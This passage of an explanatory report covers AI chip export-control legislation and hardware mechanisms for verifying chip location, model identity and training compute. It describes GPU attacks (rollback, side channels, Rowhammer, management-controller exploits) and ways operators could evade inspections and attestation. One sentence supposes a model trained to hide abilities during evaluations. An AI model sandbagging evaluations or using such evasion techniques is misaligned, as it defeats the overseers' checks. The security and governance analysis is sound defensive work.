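The final rule may require companies to inform BIS, the US export-control agency, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, even if there is no evidence of smuggling. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which should prevent many false alarms. They might also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism.

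Commerce could also verify the location and ownership of exported chips itself, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This conflicts with CAIS Action Fund's assurance that location data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report".

The group also overstates the Act's wording when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the June text, the Act may not be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing disables a chip outside a permitted area). The clause doesn't prohibit vendors from adding such features, and another clause preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws.

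The Secretary could waive any of these requirements after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips that the Act does not cover. Congress would receive at least 30 days' notice, with supporting figures.

### From May 2025 to the defence bill

Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, that version required, within 180 days, mechanisms that verify a chip's location. Its definition allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms but did not mention audits (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A later draft added audits and company certifications (U.S. House of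 Representatives), and by the end of August an amendment had extended the deadline to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters need confidence that their chips do not end up with the Chinese military.

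Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the committee's version with the original. Together with the June text, the comparison shows a bill that became slower and more flexible:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Audits named as an option | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule on reporting to BIS | Required | Required | Optional |
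| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Adopting suitable stronger mechanisms | Required | Optional | Optional |

The annual defence bill then offered a faster route than a separate vote, because Congress almost always passes it. By mid-July the Act was in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted as *Tech* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

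On the same day, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). This change removed one argument against the bill but did not settle whether location checks would work.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers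 to follow.

### Is location verification feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the bill before the House committee voted. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that unproven security features could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to evaluate the proposals with NIST and the industry before imposing any requirement.

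NVIDIA belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but its engineers may have been more optimistic in private. On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published an account from Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives answered questions about technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

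Foster's recollection is weak evidence on its own, since he supports the bill and no document backs it up. CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", which is also a modest claim. NVIDIA provided stronger evidence less than three weeks after Foster's interview, when it announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud providers, which includes location checks.

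These statements may not contradict the trade group, because "feasible" can refer to different tasks. Estimating the country of a cooperative customer's GPU from network delays is clearly possible, and Alpay and Alpay did better than that without the vendor's help. The Act calls for reliable verification, which has to work across many networks and against owners who cheat, and no public test has shown that yet. The office of Senator Cotton, whose Senate bill matches Huizenga's, conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof".

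The later drafts address part of the industry's objection by not requiring an on-chip mechanism and by allowing a data centre without an internet connection to use audits. But the Act could therefore take effect without any chip having to prove its location.

The industry is also divided. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Act, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expect verification to bring faster export approvals and access to new markets. The June text gives them some reason to expect this, because it would require Commerce's report to include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the mechanisms.

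### Slow deadlines and predictable inspections

Some critics think the Act demands too little. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027 and that stronger ones could take about four years. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner, and Rehman urges Americans to press for that. A year seems long for audits, which need no new technology. It may not be too long for signed pings, because the vendor has to write and test firmware and someone has to install and protect the landmarks.

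Rehman's other main complaint is that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner that knows the inspection date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, and a provider that has lent GPUs to a forbidden customer nearby could bring them back for the day. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced or short-notice visits for this reason. The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its regulations.

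Inspectors who arrive without warning can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a provider lists 1,000 GPUs but has secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those GPUs has a more than 99% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the provider has sold only 10, the chance falls to about 40%, and the inspector would need a larger sample or more visits.

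Signed pings would make it harder to keep GPUs in another country between inspections and bring them back for the next one, because each GPU would have to answer a nearby landmark server every day. Inspections can expose a PC that has been answering in a GPU's place with a copied key. The June text allows Commerce to require both pings and inspections.

Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If a failed check stopped the chip from working, the system would be close to the kill switch that supporters of the Chip Security Act have promised to avoid.

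## Can the chip prove which model or program it ran?

A GPU's attestation report does not show which model the GPU ran. The measurements that Gu and colleagues found in an H100's report cover firmware and configuration, but not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the users' prompts or the programs that the host sends to the GPU. A GPU serving a medical chatbot would normally report the same measurements as one simulating the weather.

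Evidence about the model has to come from the software that loads it, so something has to measure that software too.

### Extending the chain to the weights

Confidential computing provides a starting point, because the CPU measures a confidential virtual machine (VM) as it starts. Software inside the VM can then continue the chain:

1. The CPU measures the VM's image, which should include the operating system and the GPU driver.
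2. The VM hashes a container and starts it. A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs, in this case the program that serves the model.
3. The container hashes the weights as it loads them.
4. The VM puts these hashes into the field of the CPU's report that is reserved for the user's data, and the CPU signs the report.

The CPU measures only the VM's image. It signs the other hashes without checking them, so a VM could report the hash of one model while loading another. A verifier can rely on the hash of the weights only if it recognises the image and the container as software that computes and reports hashes correctly.

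*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system of this kind built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines. Each enclave creates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The model's owner checks the attestation, then encrypts the weights so that only that enclave can read them. NVIDIA describes a similar sequence for its GPUs, in which the VM receives a model's decryption key only after the CPU and GPU evidence has passed verification.

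If the CPU checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, the weights could change in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes checking them on the GPU itself, which is also faster. This check works on current hardware, but adding hardware attestation requires a newer Intel technology that extends a confidential VM's protection to the GPU.

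### A worked example with model M

Suppose a provider claims to serve model M, unaltered, and to pass every reply through safety filter F. M's developer has published the hash of the weights. The provider's VM image is V, and its container, which includes F, is C. A customer who wants to verify the claim needs nine links:

| Link | Evidence | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The CPU is genuine and isolates the VM | CPU report | Intel or AMD |
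| 2. The GPU is genuine and has NVIDIA's firmware | GPU report | NVIDIA |
| 3. The VM sends its work to that GPU | Encrypted session with the GPU | The driver in V |
| 4. The VM started from V | Measurement in the CPU report | Intel or AMD |
| 5. V started C | Hash in the user's field | V |
| 6. C loaded M | Hash of the weights | C, and M's developer for the correct value |
| 7. C passes every reply through F | Source code of C | Whoever has read it |
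| 8. V and C come from the source code shown | Same hashes after a rebuild | Whoever repeats the build |
| 9. The reply came from this VM | Encryption key named in the CPU report | V and C |

If C's source code is secret, link 7 fails. The customer can still tell that the provider runs the same container every day, but not whether that container applies F. Link 6 fails too, because C computes the hash of the weights. Having V compute that hash would help only partly, since C could ignore the weights it receives and use others hidden among its own files.

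If nobody can reproduce the build, link 8 fails. Compilers often write the build time or folder names into their output, so two untampered builds of the same source can have different hashes. The customer can then read the source but cannot match it to the hash in the report, so they have to trust whoever built the software.

An auditor can establish both links for customers who trust the auditor by reading the secret source, building the container and publishing its hash. Alternatively, the build can run inside a trusted execution environment that signs the hashes of the source and the finished container. This shows which source the container was built from, but someone still has to read that source.

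It is hard to check that a model is unaltered because many providers quantise their models, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this changes the hash completely. Schnabl and colleagues handle this by quantising the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the old hash to the new one. The statement proves where the smaller model came from but not that it behaves like the original. A provider can also change a model's behaviour by adding a hidden instruction to every prompt, so the configuration files need hashes as well.

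Link 9 is easy to neglect. A provider could keep one machine running the promised model for inspectors and send ordinary customers to a cheaper model elsewhere. To prevent this, each customer's own software has to check the report and encrypt prompts with the key named in it.

### What can still go wrong after a correct start

If all nine links hold, the customer knows that the right code started and loaded the right weights, but the service could still behave differently from its description.

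The filter may be poor. A hash identifies F exactly but doesn't show how many harmful replies it misses. Nor does a hash of M show how often the model produces harmful output. An unquantised Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights would have passed any integrity check, produced toxic output in 2.6% of cases when Schnabl and colleagues tested it on a toxicity benchmark.

The provider may also be able to change the system after the CPU signs its report. If V lets an administrator log in, that person can replace the filter an hour later. An attacker might instead damage the weights in memory or exploit a bug in a running program.

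*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the last of these can happen on a GPU. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. If the function writes past the end of an array, it can overwrite that address and make the program jump to different code. Guo and colleagues had already shown that this works on NVIDIA GPUs. The overwrite does not change the program's file, so the file's hash still matches.

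The attacker may not need a bug in the GPU program. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot with several genuine AI models. An attacker who controls the CPU program could launch a different one of these models in place of the obstacle detector, and it might report "no obstacle" on most inputs. Every file on the robot would still have a correct hash.

### Tracing a program while it runs

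WarpGuard, developed by a team mostly from NVIDIA, uses control-flow attestation, which checks the order in which a program's parts run. Before deployment, the verifier maps every permitted move from one part of the program to another. Code inserted into the running program then records the moves the program makes, and the verifier compares them with the map.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one would produce too much data. But NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore makes one record for the whole warp, and makes separate records only when its threads take different paths. It also records which GPU program the CPU launched, from where and with how many threads, so it can reveal that an obstacle detector was swapped.

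The team repeated Guo and colleagues' attack, making a program jump from one function, which adds 1, into a second, which adds 10. Both functions were legitimate parts of the program, but the map had no permitted move from the end of the first into the second, so the verifier detected the attack.

The protection made AI models much slower. The team tested eight of them on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Recording only the start of each function made the models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and recording every block of code made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. ResNet-50, an image classifier, still processed 82.1 queries a second with the lighter method, but YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, processed only 0.22 with the heavier one.

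Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the extra code. Some CPUs have hardware that traces programs with less than 5% overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent. Cloud providers are unlikely to accept even the lower slowdown of 1.9 times, so the method probably needs new GPU hardware before they will use it.

WarpGuard's prototype is also incomplete. It collects traces from the CPU but does not check them, and a person has to inspect the list of launched programs. It identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash not designed to resist deliberate forgery. A hijacked GPU program could overwrite the trace before the verifier reads it. WarpGuard does not cover programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch compile at runtime.

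A more basic problem with using WarpGuard to check the provider in the example is that it trusts the operating system and drivers. This suits a robot's owner who fears malicious sensor data, but a dishonest cloud provider controls both unless they are part of a measured confidential VM. Tracing would also be a poor way to notice swapped weights, which determine most of a neural network's behaviour, because two models with the same structure but different weights would run mostly the same GPU programs in the same order.

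### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

The chain from the CPU to the weights requires confidential mode, which slows the GPU down. NVIDIA says its GPUs keep up to 98% of their normal performance in this mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides independent figures from a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors, where each workload ran with confidential mode on and off. NVIDIA used the newer B300, also with Intel's confidential VMs.

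| Tested by | Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token replies | 4 B200 | 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token replies | 8 B200 | 2.8–3.6% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token replies | 8 B200 | 14.4% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output |
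| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 256-token replies | 1 B200 | Under 1% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 10–13% more time |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 24% more time |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024-token replies | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% less output |

A token is a word or part of a word. The MiniMax tests used 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous requests.

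NVIDIA published results for 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Only two kept 98% or more of normal output, and the average was about 96%. The headline figure is therefore close to NVIDIA's best result, although even the worst, a loss of 7.5%, is modest.

The much larger losses on a single GPU come mainly from software. In confidential mode, each command from the host to the GPU takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the serving software sent about 185 commands for every step in which the model produced new tokens:

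185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

A step had previously taken 4.5 milliseconds, so output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Bundling many commands into one removes most of this slowdown. It also helps to let the GPU start its next step while the host is still reading the last result. These changes were not yet standard in the serving software that Asad and Grunseid tested, so a customer who installs an ordinary version may lose over 30% of output.

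Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It reduced the speed of joint operations across four B200s by about 10%. Training involves a lot of this traffic. Serving a model involves less, and most of it occurs while the GPUs process the prompt, so the average delay per token is smaller when the reply is long.

Neither benchmark covers everything a customer would notice. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and VM startup take, and they tested only one server. In confidential mode, GPUs cannot send data directly to a network card, so traffic to another server must pass through the CPUs at both ends. This is a serious obstacle for the largest training runs, which use thousands of GPUs.

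Confidential mode also turns off NVIDIA's detailed GPU profiling and some of its timers, because they could leak secrets. This mode gives the best evidence of what started, but without those tools an operator has less information about what the GPU does afterwards.

### Attaching an audit result to a model

A hash tells a customer which model is running, but most customers would rather know whether it is safe. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to connect the two:

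1. The model's owner sends encrypted weights to an enclave, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions and test code. Neither can read the other's files.
2. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement containing the hashes of the model and the test, together with the score.
3. It publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded the model with that hash. It returns the reply with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

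Keeping the questions secret stops the owner from training the model on them. A user who receives a harmful reply can show a regulator that it came from a model with a passing score.

This exists as a prototype. It runs a quantised Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on CPUs, because the enclaves do not support GPUs. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the unquantised model on an ordinary GPU:

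| | Enclave on CPU | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction says 21.7 times, but according to the paper's prices, that is the ratio for an ordinary CPU without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost perhaps 5 times as much as normal, but they have not built one.

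The team suggests that an owner could audit the quantised model as an approximation of the original, then deploy the original. The two models' rates of correct answers differ by 7.5 percentage points here, so a regulator should be cautious about accepting one as a stand-in for the other.

The signed score is also only as reliable as the test. If a developer has trained a model to hide its abilities during evaluations, the enclave will sign a misleading result.

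### Proving a limit on training

Governments might agree to limit how much computation can be used to train a model. To verify compliance, an inspector would need to know how much computation went into each declared model and whether anyone had trained another in secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines a scheme in which the chip's owner would declare which data and weights each job uses. System software would check the declaration and sign a certificate for the job, and secure boot would prevent the owner from removing that software. The chip would also keep a protected count of its certificates, so the owner could not delete one without being detected.

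A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software. The comprehensive version is only a design, and checking the declarations is an unsolved problem. For example, an owner could disguise the real weights as harmless-looking output, which the system software would have to detect.

The inspector could also add up the certificates and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 1,000 GPUs running for 30 days, which is 720,000 GPU-hours. The certificates account for 650,000, and power meters show that GPUs were idle for another 40,000. That leaves 30,000 GPU-hours unexplained. If each GPU can sustain 10^15 operations a second, the missing computation is:

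30,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 10^23 operations

This is about 1% of 10^25, the training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The site could not have trained such a model in the missing time, but a hundred sites with the same gap could have together. An inspector also learns nothing from certificates about a data centre they do not know exists.

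Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are strong enough for an agreement between rival states. Replacing 4 million insecure GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They suggest adding separate devices that record network traffic and power use, and setting up whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology.

Another approach, proof-of-learning, relies less on the chip. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between copies. An inspector picks a few of these intervals at random, repeats the training for them on trusted machines, and checks that the results roughly match the saved weights. Researchers have published such protocols, but the protocols need further testing against cheating because a developer may be able to construct a false history that passes.

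Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust any chip, because anyone could check the mathematics. IFP, a US think tank, calls such proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems researchers must still solve to make them practical, including finding number formats that suit both AI and proofs.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

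*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware to support claims about what a chip ran. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. It could count the AI chip's operations and sign the total. Guarantee processors in many enclosures could then combine their counts into one statement, such as "this model was trained with less than X operations", without revealing the exact number. Opening an enclosure would erase its signing key.

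The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to continue a training run that lacks a licence. Several governments might have to approve each rule, so that no single one could shut down another's chips. Enforcement raises the same objection as the kill switches in the debate over the Chip Security Act. The system could be set up only to verify claims, but the chip's owner would have to trust that nobody could change that setting later.

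All of this is still a design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers options ranging from firmware changes on existing chips to new hardware, including using a server's network card as an early guarantee processor. An earlier outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), mentioned "guaranteeable chips by the end of calendar year 2025".

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April. It rated flexible guarantees, proof of training, and workload attestation strong enough for governments as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. The rating for workload attestation may be slightly too pessimistic, because it relies partly on the claim that GPU confidential computing works on only one GPU at a time, while Blackwell supports eight. The paper rated a related idea,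 training runs that start only after several parties have signed their approval, as "speculative".

Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to build operation counters into chips, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If the work started now, they would become widespread in mid-2032 at the earliest. NVIDIA's H100 already has operation counters, and firmware could report their counts much sooner. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who cheats.

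Even a perfect guarantee processor could not verify every claim. Petrie and colleagues give the example of someone who uses AI chips to search for flaws in a computer system. The computation is the same whether that person intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

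## Which remote attacks does a root of trust stop, and which does it miss?

A root of trust prevents remote attackers from starting unsigned firmware on a GPU, and attestation can reveal a fake GPU or an outdated firmware release. Neither detects an attacker who exploits a flaw in signed firmware or who changes an AI model in memory after the GPU has signed its report.

Remote attackers can have a lot of power over hardware they never touch. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential computing has to withstand attackers who control the host's operating system and start-up firmware, install other firmware on the GPU board, and move GPUs between virtual machines.

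### Four attackers and what the verifier sees

A hospital that rents a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode might be attacked by another customer of the same provider, an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system, a dishonest administrator, or someone who has hidden malicious code (an implant) in firmware.

The other customer may have rented the same GPU the day before and left altered firmware behind. At the next reset, secure boot finds no valid signature on that firmware and does not start it, so the hospital's verifier gets no report. A customer who uses the GPU at the same time as the hospital is harder to stop, because start-up checks don't separate two running programs.

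If the intruder replaces the hospital's virtual machine with an altered one, the measurement in the CPU's report changes, and the verifier finds the mismatch before the hospital sends any patient data. If the intruder instead waits and alters data on its way to the GPU, the GPU's integrity check fails and the hospital's software gets an error. The verifier does not detect this because it has already finished. Outside confidential mode, the intruder can read and change everything the host sends to the GPU, and the GPU will still sign a correct report about its firmware.

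A dishonest administrator can do all of this and also has the passwords for the management network. If the administrator installs an older firmware release, the report lists the older version. If the administrator swaps in another genuine GPU, the certificates identify a different chip. Both reports pass unless the hospital has decided in advance which versions and chips to accept. The administrator can also switch the server off. NVIDIA's design is not meant to prevent this, since confidential computing protects data, not availability.

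An implant in the GPU's stored firmware invalidates the signature, so secure boot stops it at the next reset. An attacker who exploits a bug to insert code into running firmware avoids that check, although the inserted code disappears at the next reset. An implant in another chip on the board, such as the baseboard management controller, does not appear in the GPU's attestation report.

The table covers these attacks and several others. The hypervisor is the host software that runs virtual machines.

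| Attack | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit GPU | Yes, if the buyer checks | It has no key certified by NVIDIA |
| Unsigned GPU firmware | Yes | Secure boot does not start it |
| Rollback to old signed firmware | Partial | The signature is valid, so the verifier may have to reject the version |
| Hypervisor alters data sent to the GPU | In confidential mode | The GPU detects the change |
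| Hypervisor cuts off the GPU | No | The design does not cover availability |
| False temperature or utilisation data | No | The host reports it and the GPU does not sign it |
| Unknown flaw in signed firmware | No | The measurement matches its reference value |
| Change after the measurement | Usually none | The report mostly describes what the GPU loaded |
| Side channels | Partial | Encryption hides contents, but not timing |
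| Compromised management controller | Partial | Confidential mode blocks its access to data, but the GPU's report omits it |

*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Attestation works well against them, but only if someone requests a report. A counterfeit could relay the request to a genuine GPU elsewhere, but in confidential mode it would have to relay the customer's work too.

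### Old firmware with a valid signature

In a rollback attack, an attacker replaces current firmware with an older release that still has a valid signature, which brings back a flaw the vendor has already fixed.

Chip designers can use a counter in the fuses to stop an attacker from loading an older firmware release with a known flaw. Each release has a security version number, and the start-up code rejects any release whose number is below the counter. For example, a vendor might fix a serious flaw in release 8 and raise the security version from 3 to 4. Once a chip has installed release 8 and raised its counter to 4, it will no longer start release 7, which has security version 3.

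The counter has drawbacks. Fuses only change in one direction, so an operator who finds that release 8 crashes an important program cannot go back. The number of fuses also limits how often the vendor can raise the counter. And a chip that has never received release 8 still has its counter at 3, so an attacker who can block updates can keep using the old flaw.

If the chip accepts an old release, the verifier must detect it by requiring a minimum version or by finding that NVIDIA has revoked the release's reference file. But the verifier can only detect the old release after it has started, so an administrator who knows when checks run could install it after one check and restore the new release before the next.

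Checking version numbers doesn't help if the newest release has a flaw that nobody has reported. A flaw may also be outside the GPU. Gu and colleagues list published attacks on AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, which hold the data and the keys before anything reaches the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine therefore also gets past the GPU's protection. AMD and Intel fix such flaws through firmware and microcode updates, so the hospital needs a minimum version for the CPU as well as for the GPU.

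### Information that leaks around the encryption

A side channel is a way to learn secrets from the side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes. Gu and colleagues took the position of someone who controls the host and looked for side channels in the traffic between the confidential virtual machine and an H100.

The driver manages the GPU by sending it commands through shared memory. Gu and colleagues identified 1,588 types of command and found that encryption covers their contents but not most of the information about the queue they wait in. An attacker on the host can therefore see when the driver sends commands, and might also change the markers that show which command comes next, causing the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder commands. The team describes this as a possible partial loss of integrity and recommends encrypting the queue information too.

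The researchers also timed data transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. This leak is minor compared with reading the data itself. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and suggested making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

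The researchers could not reach a verdict on traffic from CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, because important parts of the software are closed-source. CUDA traffic carries most AI work.

Other side channels arise inside the GPU. For example, one program can track how another uses the cache, a small, fast memory. These attacks usually require the attacker and the victim to share a GPU, so a hospital that rents a whole GPU avoids most of them. None of these leaks changes a measurement, so the verifier receives a normal report.

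### Memory errors that change a model

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of cells so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The program doesn't need permission to access the rows it damages.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate this on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000. The attacker only had to run ordinary programs on a GPU shared with the victim. Flipping a single bit reduced an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the bit was in the exponent of one of the model's weights, which sets the weight's scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

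NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data, which on these GPUs let it correct one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three are wrong, it may "correct" the block to another wrong value without warning.

Later attacks let an ordinary user take over the host by corrupting the tables that control which memory a program may access. Some worked only when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was off.

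| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged AI model |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host, IOMMU and ECC on |

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC, NVIDIA's recommended defence, was not enough. Tests on four GPU models found 387 places where two bits flipped in the same block and two places where three did. With ECC on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour. After such an error, the GPU stops working until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud, so an attacker could at least repeatedly take it offline. After nine such errors in one memory bank, the GPU flags itself as defective.

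ECC detects a two-bit error, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and programs can use the corrupted data in that time. Lin and colleagues used such errors to take over the host. They informed NVIDIA and three large cloud companies on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

Three of the four GPUs in the study were rented, and the cloud provider gave customers no way to turn on ECC, the defence that NVIDIA had recommended.

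A GPU's attestation report does not cover the model's weights, so it would stay valid if an attacker flipped bits in them. *GPUThor* does not show this happening on a GPU with confidential computing, because all four GPUs it tests are from the Ampere generation, which came before NVIDIA's confidential mode. Those GPUs use GDDR6 memory, while the H100 uses high-bandwidth memory, so the results do not establish whether the attack would work on an H100. The attacker would also need to run programs on the victim's GPU, which is difficult if the victim has rented all of it.

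The attacks that take over the host are more worrying for a provider because they let a malicious tenant do whatever a compromised operating system could, such as falsify host-reported data or read other customers' unencrypted work.

### Compromised management controllers

The baseboard management controller is a valuable target because it allows remote control of the server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 flaws in controller firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use, and wrote nine working exploits.

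One of the flaws was in the login process, so an attacker needed only a network connection to the controller to exploit it. Others required a valid login. From the controller, the researchers got into the host's operating system and confirmed that they could turn off the host's secure boot. The firmware also lacked several standard defences against memory attacks, which made the flaws easier to exploit. AMI fixed the flaws after NVIDIA reported them.

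Other sources report similar problems. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced updates in September 2025 for the management controllers in its DGX and HGX systems. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported flaws that could give attackers hardware-level control.

An attacker can take over the controller without changing the GPU's attestation report. In confidential mode, the hospital's data is still protected because the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and the GPU blocks the controller from accessing customer data. Ordinary mode has neither protection, so an intruder who uses the controller to get into the host can read whatever the host can read.

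If the controller has its own external root of trust, the operator can request a separate report on the controller's firmware, which should reveal an implant stored in flash memory. In 2019 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, found a weakness that allowed such implants and named it Cloudborne. An attacker could rent a server, plant code in its controller and leave it for the next customer. Reinstalling the operating system did not remove the code. But an attacker who exploits a bug in the controller's running firmware may never change the flash, and then the separate report looks normal too.

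### Eclypsium's demonstration on an NVIDIA platform

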